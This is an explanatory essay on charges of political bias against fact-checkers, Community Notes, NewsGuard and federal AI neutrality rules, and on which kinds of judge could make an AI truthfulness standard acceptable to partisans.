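In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues tested an accusation of bias against Twitter by asking other people to judge the sort of material Twitter judged. They took 9,000 accounts that had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to 1.

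The researchers then examined which news sites the accounts had linked to before the election. Politically balanced groups of laypeople and eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation* adds that the difference remained when only Republican laypeople did the rating, which is hard to explain by liberal bias among the raters. The researchers found similar patterns in seven other datasets, which included people from 16 countries.

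These raters judged whole outlets, though, and the study doesn't establish why Twitter suspended any particular account. Some suspensions may have had other causes, such as posts about the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Rand also warns that politically active Twitter users don't represent Americans in general, and that the analysis can't rule out bias by the platforms. He concludes that unequal suspensions alone are not evidence of bias, and says the same would be true if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts. Reason, a libertarian magazine, thought the study cast doubt on JD Vance's assumption that political bias explained the difference.

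Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, relied on users of X instead of professional judges. They studied 218,382 English-language notes proposed through Community Notes between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred each poster's likely party mainly from the accounts that person followed. Raters who usually disagree had found 19,569 of the notes helpful. About 70% of those were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Posting volume doesn't explain the difference, because Democrats outnumbered Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 posts.

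The figure of 2.3 combines two stages. Users proposed more notes on Republicans' posts (60% of the total), and raters approved a larger share of those notes (10.4%, compared with 6.8% for notes on Democrats' posts):

2.3 = (60.05 ÷ 39.95) × (10.41 ÷ 6.78) = 1.50 × 1.54

Users can propose notes on any post, and agreement between opponents is required only when the notes are rated. The Democrats among them may simply be more active. Renault and colleagues reply that raters should then have rejected a larger share of the notes on Republicans' posts, but they approved a larger share. This is good evidence that the extra notes were not merely partisan attacks. (Users did attempt such attacks, proposing 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, of which raters approved 13.) But people who search their opponents' posts harder will also find more genuine errors. If users had proposed equal numbers of notes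 on each party's posts, and the actual approval rates had held, Republicans' posts would have received about 1.5 times as many approved notes as Democrats' posts.

A helpful note isn't necessarily correct either, although MIT Sloan cites a study in which notes about COVID-19 vaccines agreed with expert judgment about 97.5% of the time. The imbalance also varied by subject. Republicans had written 82% of the flagged posts about health but only 64% of those about the economy. A truthfulness evaluation with many health questions might therefore seem more biased against Republicans than one about economics, even if both answer keys were entirely correct.

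Both studies mainly concern social media users, whereas NewsBusters counted ratings of politicians. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* is more relevant because it covers links posted by politicians. The share of these links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022 for Republicans and stayed below 1% for Democrats.

The parties therefore probably did differ in what they shared, at least online and in those years, so NewsBusters can't infer bias from its totals alone. PolitiFact may still be biased, because none of these researchers rechecked its ratings or how it chooses claims.

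### Equal treatment and equal results

Suppose members of two parties each write 1,000 posts. In one case the judge is fair and the parties differ in accuracy, and in the other the judge is slanted and the parties are equally accurate. The numbers are invented, but they give about the same ratio as the one on X.

| Number of posts | Fair judge, party A | Fair judge, party B | Slanted judge, party A | Slanted judge, party B |
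|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| False and flagged | 32 | 8 | 20 | 15 |
| True but flagged | 10 | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| All flagged | 42 | 18 | 42 | 18 |

The fair judge flags 80% of false posts and about 1% of true ones from either party, yet party A still gets 2.3 times as many flags. The slanted judge produces the same totals by being stricter with party A, so someone who sees only the bottom row can't tell which judge produced it.

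To give each party 18 flags, the fair judge would have to drop 24 of its flags on party A's posts. A partisan who demands equal totals is therefore asking for different rules for each party, though the demand may sound neutral. Party B could also complain that flags on its posts are much less reliable, since ten of its 18 flags are mistakes, compared with ten of party A's 42. The judge can't remove that difference while applying the same rules to both parties.

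The same dispute could arise over AI systems. If chatbots built for conservatives scored lower on a truthfulness evaluation than chatbots built for liberals, conservative users could tally the scores by political side and cite the gap as evidence of bias, as NewsBusters does with ratings of news outlets. The evaluation's makers could have people from both parties regrade the answers and publish the results, as Mosleh and colleagues did for news sites, but nobody has tested whether that would persuade anyone.

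### Meta's fact-checkers

Charges of bias had a larger practical effect at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The company began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016. *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025) describes the arrangement from the point of view of one of the first partners. Meta identified suspicious posts from users' reactions, how fast a post was spreading and, during major news events, keywords. The fact-checkers chose which of these posts to investigate and rated their accuracy. When they found a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people, attached a label linking to the fact-check and notified anyone who had shared it. Meta also used AI to find similar posts. People could appeal a rating.

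The fact-checkers had no power to remove posts, and Meta exempted politicians' own statements. The programme therefore didn't affect most of the claims that NewsBusters counts.

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He complained of mistakes and censorship, and said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had "destroyed more trust than they have created". Neil Brown, president of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, replied that fact-checkers had never censored anything and that Meta had set the rules. His reply answers the charge of censorship better than the charge of bias, although he also pointed out that fact-checkers show their sources.

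Zuckerberg's statement is weak evidence that the public had turned against the programme. Trump had threatened to send him to prison, and when a reporter asked whether the decision was a response to such threats, Trump said, "Probably, yeah." In an earlier survey by Meta, 63% of people who had seen its warning screens thought they were applied fairly. The company gave no figures by party, so many Republicans could still have been dissatisfied. But in polls taken in the month of the announcement, most Republicans supported labels based on fact-checkers' ratings.

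Meta replaced the programme with its own version of Community Notes. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, a note doesn't affect people's ability to see the post, so the company changed the penalty as well as who does the judging. If conservatives now complain less, it will be hard to tell whether they prefer ordinary users as judges or mind a verdict less when it doesn't reduce their readership.

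By September 2025, more than 70,000 contributors to Meta's Community Notes had written 15,000 notes, of which Meta had published 6%, or about 900 (Çıtak, 2025). A year later the company claimed more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 published notes, or about one note for every 28 contributors. It also said that over 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July. In *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, Mündges (2026) objects that these numbers are little help in judging whether the notes work.

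Indicator looked at posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the old programme. Both can be true if users write notes on different posts from those that professionals check. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, worries that the most polarising claims go without notes. If she is right, the new system may attract fewer accusations of bias partly because it produces few verdicts on those claims.

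The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has similar doubts. Its *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites delays and the small number of published notes, but the board did not evaluate how well the system works in the United States. Meta had given it only general figures, in confidence. It remains unclear whether notes on Facebook and Instagram are attached mainly to Republicans' posts, as they are on X. If so, Meta may again be accused of bias.

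Elsewhere Meta kept its fact-checkers, and the board cites media reports that it renewed their contracts for 2026 with less money. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. It has suggested that its work with fact-checkers could end, Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

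Advertising agencies have used NewsGuard's ratings of news sites to decide where to place advertisements, so a low score can cost a site money even if few readers see the score.

NewsGuard's most powerful critics are officials whom Trump chose to lead federal agencies, and U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* describes their accusations. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, now chair of the Federal Communications Commission, called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel". That month Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused it of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. He later said that it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass".

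NewsGuard replies that it applies transparent, apolitical criteria, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. The hostile media experiments show that complaints from both sides don't prove a judge is fair. The study of politicians' links provides better evidence. Its main analysis used NewsGuard's ratings, and a second, independently compiled database showed a similar trend among Republicans. Both databases could share a slant, but NewsGuard's ratings are at least not unusual. NewsGuard also gave Fox News a green shield in 2020.

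In May 2025 the FTC demanded records from NewsGuard covering most of what the company had done since 2018, including its methods, its communications and the names of employees. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. The FTC also approved a merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued, arguing that the agency was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its journalism. The FTC answered that it was investigating collusion in digital advertising. *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026) reports the agency's argument that NewsGuard could not show retaliation and had mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks.

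In April the FTC settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. FTC (2026) describes its action as stopping collusion between the largest agencies. Under the settlement, the companies may not steer clients' money according to views about whether news reporting is true or meets journalistic standards, unless a client explicitly asks them to. The next day the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying it no longer needed them.

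R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* treats the withdrawal as a victory for NewsGuard. The company disagreed, because the settlement extended the restriction on Omnicom to more of NewsGuard's potential customers. A federal judge refused to suspend the FTC's measures while the case continued, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and at a hearing on October 6, 2026, the appeals judges also asked its lawyer what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. They do not appear to have ruled yet.

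The FTC's restrictions don't depend on any finding that NewsGuard rated a site wrongly. A company that rates AI systems could be just as vulnerable if it relied on a few large customers, since officials could pressure those customers without disputing a score. Officials and competing publishers started the dispute, not the public. Few of the people who installed NewsGuard's browser extension in the 2020 experiment disliked it, although partisans may feel differently after hearing the accusations.

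### Federal standards for AI

The Trump administration, which objects to NewsGuard's verdicts on news, has set its own requirements for truthful AI. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the guidance on the order that the Office of Management and Budget issued to agencies in December, restates the order's two principles.

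The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A company could apparently meet that last condition by disclosing its model's partisan lean.

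The first principle is a truthfulness standard and the second is closer to even-handedness. They can conflict when the evidence on a disputed question favours one party, because a truthful answer may look partisan to the other. The guidance contains no method for deciding whether the model has followed the facts or a dogma, and it sets no answer key or minimum score. Each agency decides for itself whether a model complies, so two agencies could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

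Agencies mostly have to collect documents. They must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for other information, such as the instructions that shape a model's replies, the results of political bias tests, and scores on tests of honesty or accuracy. The guidance lets agencies choose whether to request the bias results, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that sellers would have to measure and disclose political bias.

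Hickok (2026) thinks the rules are too weak, because sellers can evaluate their own models and existing contracts get little scrutiny. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, and before exercising an option to extend them. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

The opposite objection is that governments shouldn't judge political neutrality at all. NewsGuard made that argument about news in its petition to the FTC, saying that no government body should decide "what news people consume". The objection is weaker here because the government is choosing products for its own use, and companies can still sell other models to everyone else. But a company that doesn't want to maintain two versions might change its public chatbot to suit federal buyers. The order's title also adopts one side's complaint, since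 conservatives use "woke" to describe left-wing attitudes. A Democrat could reasonably wonder whether officials would look as hard for a right-wing slant.

By March 11, 2026, agencies had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. The guidance tells them to make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. It is unclear whether any agency has ended a contract or rejected a model on these grounds. The guidance doesn't require agencies to publish the reports they receive or their conclusions, so the public may have no verdicts to accept or reject.

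Surveys suggest that many partisans would judge a federal standard partly by who runs the government. They may never see the other party apply this guidance. Unless OMB extends it, it expires on December 11, 2027, more than a year before the next presidential term begins.

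## Experiments on what makes a judge acceptable to those who lose

PolitiFact and NewsGuard lost business because of complaints of bias, but people who lose in court usually comply, even though almost every case disappoints at least one side. In *Why Do We Comply With the Judicial Branch?*, the political scientist James Gibson attributes this to legitimacy. People obey a ruling they dislike if they think the court has the right to make it. Gibson, Lodge and Woodson write in *Losing, but Accepting* that "legitimacy is for losers." Winners rarely question a court's right to decide in their favour, so only the losers' reactions show how much legitimacy it has.

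Researchers can therefore test perceived legitimacy by asking people who disagree with a decision whether they still accept the institution's right to make it. The polls on fact-checkers didn't do this. A Democrat who told pollsters that fact-checkers were fair may never have seen one reject something she believed.

Gibson's main example is the US Supreme Court's ruling on the 2000 presidential election. The justices split five to four, largely along ideological lines, and more than 500 law professors challenged the decision's legitimacy, but opposition ended almost at once, even among Democrats. Gibson concedes that some people may simply have been tired or resigned. *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?* (Gibson, Caldeira and Spence, 2005) provides better evidence, from an experiment within a national survey. Legitimacy made people more willing to accept a policy they opposed,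 and the Supreme Court was better than Congress at turning its legitimacy into acceptance.

Courts have advantages that a company rating AI systems lacks. In the experiment by Gibson, Lodge and Woodson, seeing judicial symbols such as the robe and gavel strengthened the link between support for the Supreme Court and acceptance of an unwelcome ruling, at least among people who had paid the Court little attention. Newer courts often have trouble getting losers to comply, and the companies that rate AI systems are all new.

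Even a long-established court can lose support after an unpopular ruling. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (Gibson, 2024) reports that the share of Americans who gave no supportive answer to any of three questions about the Court's legitimacy rose from 25.5% in March 2021 to 45.0% just after the ruling. It was 40.7% in February 2023. The last two surveys did not differ significantly on Gibson's full measure of legitimacy, so the loss of support had lasted at least seven months.

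### Fair procedure and accurate verdicts

The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied why people accept court rulings that go against them, and he attributes it mainly to fair procedure. Fair procedure has four parts: people can tell their side of the story (voice), the judge applies the rules without bias (neutrality), and officials treat people with dignity (respect) and seem to want to do right by everyone (trust).

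Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, compared how perceptions of fair procedure and of accurate verdicts influence the courts' legitimacy. In 2012 they asked 1,603 Americans how fairly courts behave, how often they convict the innocent or free the guilty, and whether people should obey judges they disagree with. Opinions of procedure predicted legitimacy best, followed by opinions of accuracy. Part of the influence of procedure came from a belief that fair procedures produce accurate verdicts, but most was independent of it.

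The survey probably makes procedure look more important than it is. It measured procedure partly by how often respondents thought courts decide on the law rather than personal bias, and legitimacy partly by whether they thought judges let prejudice or personal opinion decide cases. Anyone who thinks judges are biased will rate courts low on both, so the two would correlate even if neither caused the other. Only 9% of respondents had been in court in the previous two years, so most were describing the courts' reputation.

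If the finding carries over to AI, a partisan who disputes the answer key might still accept the judge because of how it reached its answers. But respect and trust had the strongest influence in the survey, and someone reading a leaderboard never meets the people who run it. She may have only their replies to complaints as evidence of how they treat people.

### Panels whose decision people disagree with

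Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, applied Gibson's test to judgments about misleading posts. They asked 3,000 Americans to consider various "juries" deciding whether a post on a platform such as Facebook should be labeled "harmfully misleading". Participants had to suppose that each jury had background information, could search for more, and had made a decision they disagreed with.

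Each participant rated 20 juries, presented in ten pairs. Six consisted of experts, 12 consisted of laypeople, and two, including a coin flip, were not really juries. Expert juries always had three members. Lay juries had 3, 30 or 3,000 members, who either had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning or faced no requirement. Some juries discussed the post, while in others the members judged it independently. Participants rated how much they agreed with five statements about each jury, for example that it could be trusted and that it should be the authority making these decisions. The legitimacy score is the average of these ratings, from 1 to 7. After each pair, participants chose the jury they preferred.

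| Who decides | Legitimacy score |
|---|---|
| Domain experts, such as health professionals for medical posts | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Professional journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced lay jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative lay jury | 3.45 |
| Users of the platform | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the social media company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

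*Juries in the table have three members who do not discuss the post, and the lay members have passed no test.*

Even the experts scored barely above 4, the neutral point. The scores are low partly because participants were told to imagine disagreeing. The differences between scores are more informative, and the algorithm scored only 0.19 points higher than a coin flip.

Small lay juries scored 0.17 points higher when they were politically balanced than when they were nationally representative. All three kinds of lay jury scored higher with 30 members than with 3, but increasing the size to 3,000 added nothing more. The knowledge test also raised the scores of all three kinds. Discussion added 0.16 points for domain experts and about as much for most other juries, but almost nothing for small, politically balanced juries that hadn't taken the knowledge test. Perhaps participants expected three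 people chosen for their politics to argue.

With 30 members, a knowledge test and discussion, the nationally representative jury scored 4.21 and the balanced jury 4.15, about the same as domain experts who judged independently. Balance no longer gave an advantage, possibly because a representative group of 30 would include people from both parties anyway. Domain experts who discussed the post still scored higher, at about 4.33, but when participants had to choose between two juries, they picked these experts and the best lay juries about equally often (66% to 68% of the time).

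### Experts, citizens and party

Republicans rated expert juries lower than Democrats did, and the gap was wider for fact-checkers than for domain experts. But among basic juries like those in the table, Republicans still rated these two kinds of expert jury highest. The parties largely agreed about lay juries and algorithms.

Republicans rated the best lay juries above experts who discussed the post, Democrats preferred the experts, and independents rated the two about equally (4.01 and 3.98). The knowledge test generally raised Republicans' ratings of lay juries too, though with no clear gain for balanced juries, so they weren't rejecting knowledge as such. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans object to who the experts are more than to expertise. This fits the earlier finding that most Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side.

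The score measures more than perceived legitimacy. Two of its five statements are about who should decide, while the others cover satisfaction, trust and impartiality. Participants also never saw a decision. Someone told to imagine disagreeing with an unspecified ruling has less to be angry about than someone who sees a panel reject her view of abortion or immigration. Martel and colleagues suggest studying how people's views of a panel change after several real decisions, some welcome and some not.

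The fieldwork took place in July and August 2023, before chatbots did much fact-checking. Respondents probably took "computer algorithm" to mean a hidden filter on Facebook, not a system that people question in public and that can give reasons, so an AI judge might score better now. But even people who find an AI's fact-checks credible may want a person to have the final say.

### How Community Notes requires agreement

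A politically balanced panel can still decide by majority. Community Notes is stricter and requires each note to have support from people who usually disagree. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version of the system, which then had that name.

The system starts from users' ratings of notes as helpful or unhelpful. It doesn't ask anyone's party. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, it looks for whatever difference in viewpoint best accounts for the way people vote, and places every rater on a single line accordingly. In practice, the two ends of the line may resemble left and right. It then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings in this formula:

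Predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The last term accounts for approval that comes from only one end of the line. The note's score is the approval that remains after the system adjusts for viewpoint and rater leniency. Under the 2022 rule, X displays a note if its score is at least 0.40 and marks it unhelpful if its score is −0.08 or below. Notes with scores in between are labeled "needs more ratings" and stay unpublished.

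Suppose that "helpful" counts as 1 and "unhelpful" as 0, that the general average is 0.3, and that all raters are equally lenient. Left-wing raters have a viewpoint of +1 and right-wing raters −1. Each of two notes gets 100 ratings:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 81 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 1 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| All raters who find it helpful | 82% | 75% |
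| Note's slant | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Note's score | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Result | Not displayed | Displayed |

For note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.9 for left-wing raters and 0.3 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.1 for right-wing raters, which matches how they voted. Note A is more popular overall but loses because almost all its support comes from one side. Recruiting another thousand left-wing raters who voted the same way would not raise its score.

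The rule can also hold back a correct note. If, for example, a false claim is popular on the right and 95% of left-wing raters rate a note correcting it as helpful, at least 45% of right-wing raters would have to agree before the note appeared. At 40%, the note's score would be 0.375 and readers would not see it, however strong the evidence. This is most likely on subjects that divide the parties, where an accepted judge would be most useful.

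A note also takes time to earn a high score. According to *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), the system removes the effects of viewpoint and leniency from a note's ratings, adds them up, and divides the total by the number of ratings plus a constant. This keeps a few early ratings from deciding the result. If the constant were 5, note B would score 0.30 after ten ratings and 0.40 after 40, even if raters' opinion of it never changed.

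Raters had approved only about 9% of the English-language notes that Renault and colleagues studied on X. Some of the rest were presumably poor or attracted few raters, so that figure doesn't show how many good notes partisan disagreement had blocked. Even with the rule, X's notes flag Republicans more often than Democrats.

*Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still places viewpoints on a single line, because a more complicated model might mistake noise for real differences. The rule can therefore miss disputes that divide people in some other way. Disagreements about AI itself, for instance, may not divide people the same way as disagreements about taxes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) analysed 34.6 million ratings from 406,181 people. An evaluation with a few hundred reviewers would have far less data from which to infer viewpoints, so its makers would probably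 have to ask reviewers about their politics.

None of this shows that losers accept the result. Even the politically balanced juries in Martel's experiment had no rule requiring opponents to agree. People whose side helped approve a note have a reason to respect it, but they may instead think that those who voted for it don't really represent their side.

### Explanations and who gives them

People may trust Community Notes because ordinary users write them or because the notes give reasons. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) tested these explanations separately in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*. They showed 36 real posts, half of them misleading, to a politically balanced sample of 1,810 Americans. One group saw no fact-checks. For each of the other groups, every misleading post came with either a flag credited to expert fact-checkers, a flag credited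 to community fact-checkers, or a note explaining what was wrong.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert flag, 0.57 for the community flag and 0.63 for the note. Crediting the community instead of experts lowered trust slightly. Explanations increased trust among supporters of both Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

The increase in trust was smallest where people were least willing to accept a verdict. Replacing an expert flag with a note raised Trump supporters' trust by about 4 percentage points when the post was neutral or favoured the other side. When the post suited their own politics, the gain was only 2.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for Biden supporters. Among people who said they relied little on fact-checks, the note had no significant advantage over the flag.

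It's less clear which camp explanations help more. When Drolsbach and colleagues added an explicit warning label to the notes in a second experiment with 675 people, trust rose by 2.5 points among Trump supporters and fell by 2.6 among Biden supporters. The researchers then combined the two experiments to compare a community flag alone with the same flag plus an explanation. With the explanation, trust was 6.7 points higher among Trump supporters and 3.5 points higher among Biden supporters. Explanations seem to help both camps, but the evidence doesn't show that they close the gap between them. In the experiment with the influencer's attack on a news outlet, an explanation of the checker's method did narrow the gap, so the effect may depend on whether the explanation covers the error or the method.

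All the notes in these experiments were correct, and raters with differing viewpoints had already found them helpful on X. A badly argued explanation, or one that a reader's own side had rejected, might help less.

### Fairness and support

In the survey by King and colleagues, perceived fairness best predicted support for measures against misinformation. Its regression weight was 0.62, compared with 0.30 for effectiveness and −0.07 for intrusiveness. Fairness mattered slightly more to Republicans than to Democrats. Many participants thought that banning repeat offenders would work but opposed it anyway. Labels and notifications were among the more popular measures.

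People who like a policy tend to call it fair, so "fair" may partly mean "good" here. The researchers did not vary fairness, so they can't show that making a measure fairer would win support. They did randomly assign whether the government would impose the measures or companies would act on their own. People supported the same measures less when the government would impose them, and the difference was larger among Republicans and independents than among Democrats.

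### Features for an AI truthfulness evaluation

None of these researchers studied a truthfulness score for an AI system. In this table, "tested" means they tested the feature on judgments about social media posts, and "extrapolated" means the feature is a guess from related evidence.

| Possible feature | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Subject experts decide the answer key | Tested | Highest score among the basic juries in Martel and colleagues |
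| About 30 citizens who have passed a knowledge test discuss and decide disputed answers | Tested | Level with experts overall, and above them among Republicans |
| The makers publish a reason for each answer in the key | Tested | Higher trust on both sides in Drolsbach and colleagues |
| People set the key, and an AI only applies it | Extrapolated | Low scores for an algorithm that decides alone |
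| An answer counts only if reviewers from both camps accept it | Extrapolated | The Community Notes rule |
| Anyone can challenge an answer and get a reasoned reply | Extrapolated | Tyler and Sevier on courts |
| A private body issues the score, without a government mandate | Extrapolated | King and colleagues on who carries out a measure |
| The score informs users and does not ban a system | Extrapolated | King and colleagues on labels and bans |

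The first two features suit different parties, since Democrats prefer experts and Republicans prefer well-qualified citizens. Experts could write the key and citizens could review it, but Martel and colleagues didn't test a combination. They do suggest that panels could set the standards for training and evaluating algorithms, which is close to having a panel approve a key that an AI grader then applies.

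A citizens' panel couldn't discuss every question. Ten minutes on each of the 6,000 questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience would take 1,000 hours. But only 18% of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified are political, and a panel could discuss those 180 in 30 hours. It could also take a random sample of the rest, so that critics couldn't accuse the benchmark's makers of hiding bad questions there.

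Requiring both camps to accept an answer would have the same drawback as on X, because either camp could keep a well-supported answer out of the key by rejecting it. The makers could instead publish one score for answers both camps accept and another for answers only the experts endorse, and list the disputed questions. Readers could then see how much of a system's score depends on answers their side rejects.

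Gibson's test could show whether any of this works. Researchers could ask people from both parties some disputed factual questions, then show each person an answer key that marks some of their answers wrong, along with a chatbot's score based on that key. They could randomly vary who had approved the key and whether it came with reasons. They would then ask whether the body that approved the key should judge the next system, as well as whether the score was accurate.

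## Whether an honesty standard needs the consent of partisans

The experiments on panels and explanations measured perceived legitimacy, which can differ from a judge's actual right to decide. One party may deny that right when the judge has it, and everyone may be content with a judge who lacks it. Polls alone therefore can't settle whether an honesty standard needs partisans' consent, which is partly a question for political philosophy.

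### The proposal in *Truthful AI*

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard that would forbid AI systems to make "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as such. It wouldn't matter why the system made the statement or whether it harmed anyone. A system could nearly always decline to answer.

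Suppose a sales chatbot claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one kind. A judge scores the claim's accuracy from 0 to 1, using everything now known, and gives it 0.1. A set of benchmark AI systems then scores the same claim using what the chatbot could have known. In one version of the proposal, the claim is negligent only if both scores fall below a threshold, say 0.3. The chatbot has therefore broken the rule if the benchmark systems give the claim 0.2, but not if they give it 0.6, perhaps because the laboratory results that disproved it came out later.

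Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of judge. Certifiers would test whole systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that someone challenged afterwards. Software could handle most challenges cheaply, and a few hard cases would go to expert panels or juries of ordinary people. The standard could be optional, with a certificate for companies that wanted one, or mandatory for an app store, an industry or a country.

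The proposal is lenient on controversial questions. A chatbot could not state as fact that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but it could say that this seems true in most places and that many people interpret the evidence differently. It could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

Evans and colleagues worry about political capture. Officials might appoint sympathetic judges, whose early rulings could last for years as precedents or through AI graders the judges had approved. As safeguards, Evans and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on evidence than on precedent, that AI systems be free to voice dissenting views with a caveat, and that there be more than one judge. They think a captured standard would do less damage if it applied only to AI, because people could still argue for new ideas, but they fear the controls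 might spread to human speech.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) went further in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, arguing that companies should have a legal duty to reduce "careless speech" (plausible, confident answers that contain subtle errors) and to bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. American publishers, by contrast, have no general duty to strangers to be accurate, according to a legal scholar cited in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), although they can be liable for defamation and, in some courts, for carelessly misstating a verifiable fact.

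In July 2026 the FTC, which NewsGuard is suing, proposed its own legal standard. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would act against companies that distort their systems' answers to serve undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, that users neither requested nor would reasonably expect. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers might be breaking the law.

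In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the FTC has not identified a single deceived consumer and ignores a Supreme Court ruling that gave video games full First Amendment protection. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The FTC might avoid that role if it had internal documents revealing a company's aims. Without them, it would have to decide for itself which answer was accurate, and the president's appointees would become the kind of judge that Evans and colleagues feared.

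### The argument from disagreement

The critics' unease can be turned into a general argument against truthfulness standards:

1. A standard that binds the AI systems everyone uses exercises power over everyone.
2. Such power is legitimate only if all reasonable people could accept its grounds.
3. Many partisans reject the standard's verdicts.
4. The standard is therefore illegitimate.

A law that fined companies for false answers would clearly exercise power over the companies and over users, who could no longer get the forbidden answers. Both are free to ignore an optional certificate, but it can become compulsory in practice. If Apple required one for its app store, or if companies changed their public chatbots to satisfy federal buyers, most users would be subject to the standard even without a law.

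A defender might reply that someone always has this power, because without a standard a few companies decide what chatbots tell everyone. Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, makes a similar point about climate policy and genetically modified crops, where the realistic alternative to one set of coercive rules is usually another set. The reply is weaker for AI, because a government can leave chatbots' accuracy to the market and existing law, and a user who dislikes one company's chatbot can switch to another. The argument's first step therefore holds for a legal rule but not for a certificate that companies can do without.

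### Whether power needs grounds that everyone could accept

The second step comes from the tradition of public reason. The philosopher John Rawls thought that free people will always disagree about religion and morality, so the state should justify its most basic uses of power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. By "reasonable" he meant, in part, willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do. He allowed appeals to the conclusions of science only "when these are not controversial", a phrase Kappel quotes. David Estlund, also in this tradition, adds that a legitimate procedure must do better than chance at finding the right answer, where there is one, because otherwise people would have no more reason to obey it than to obey a coin flip.

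Other philosophers base legitimacy on good results. Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgment. If a truthfulness standard prevented many dangerous medical errors, it could pass this test even for people who distrusted it. Good results are harder to identify on political questions, because partisans often disagree about which results are good.

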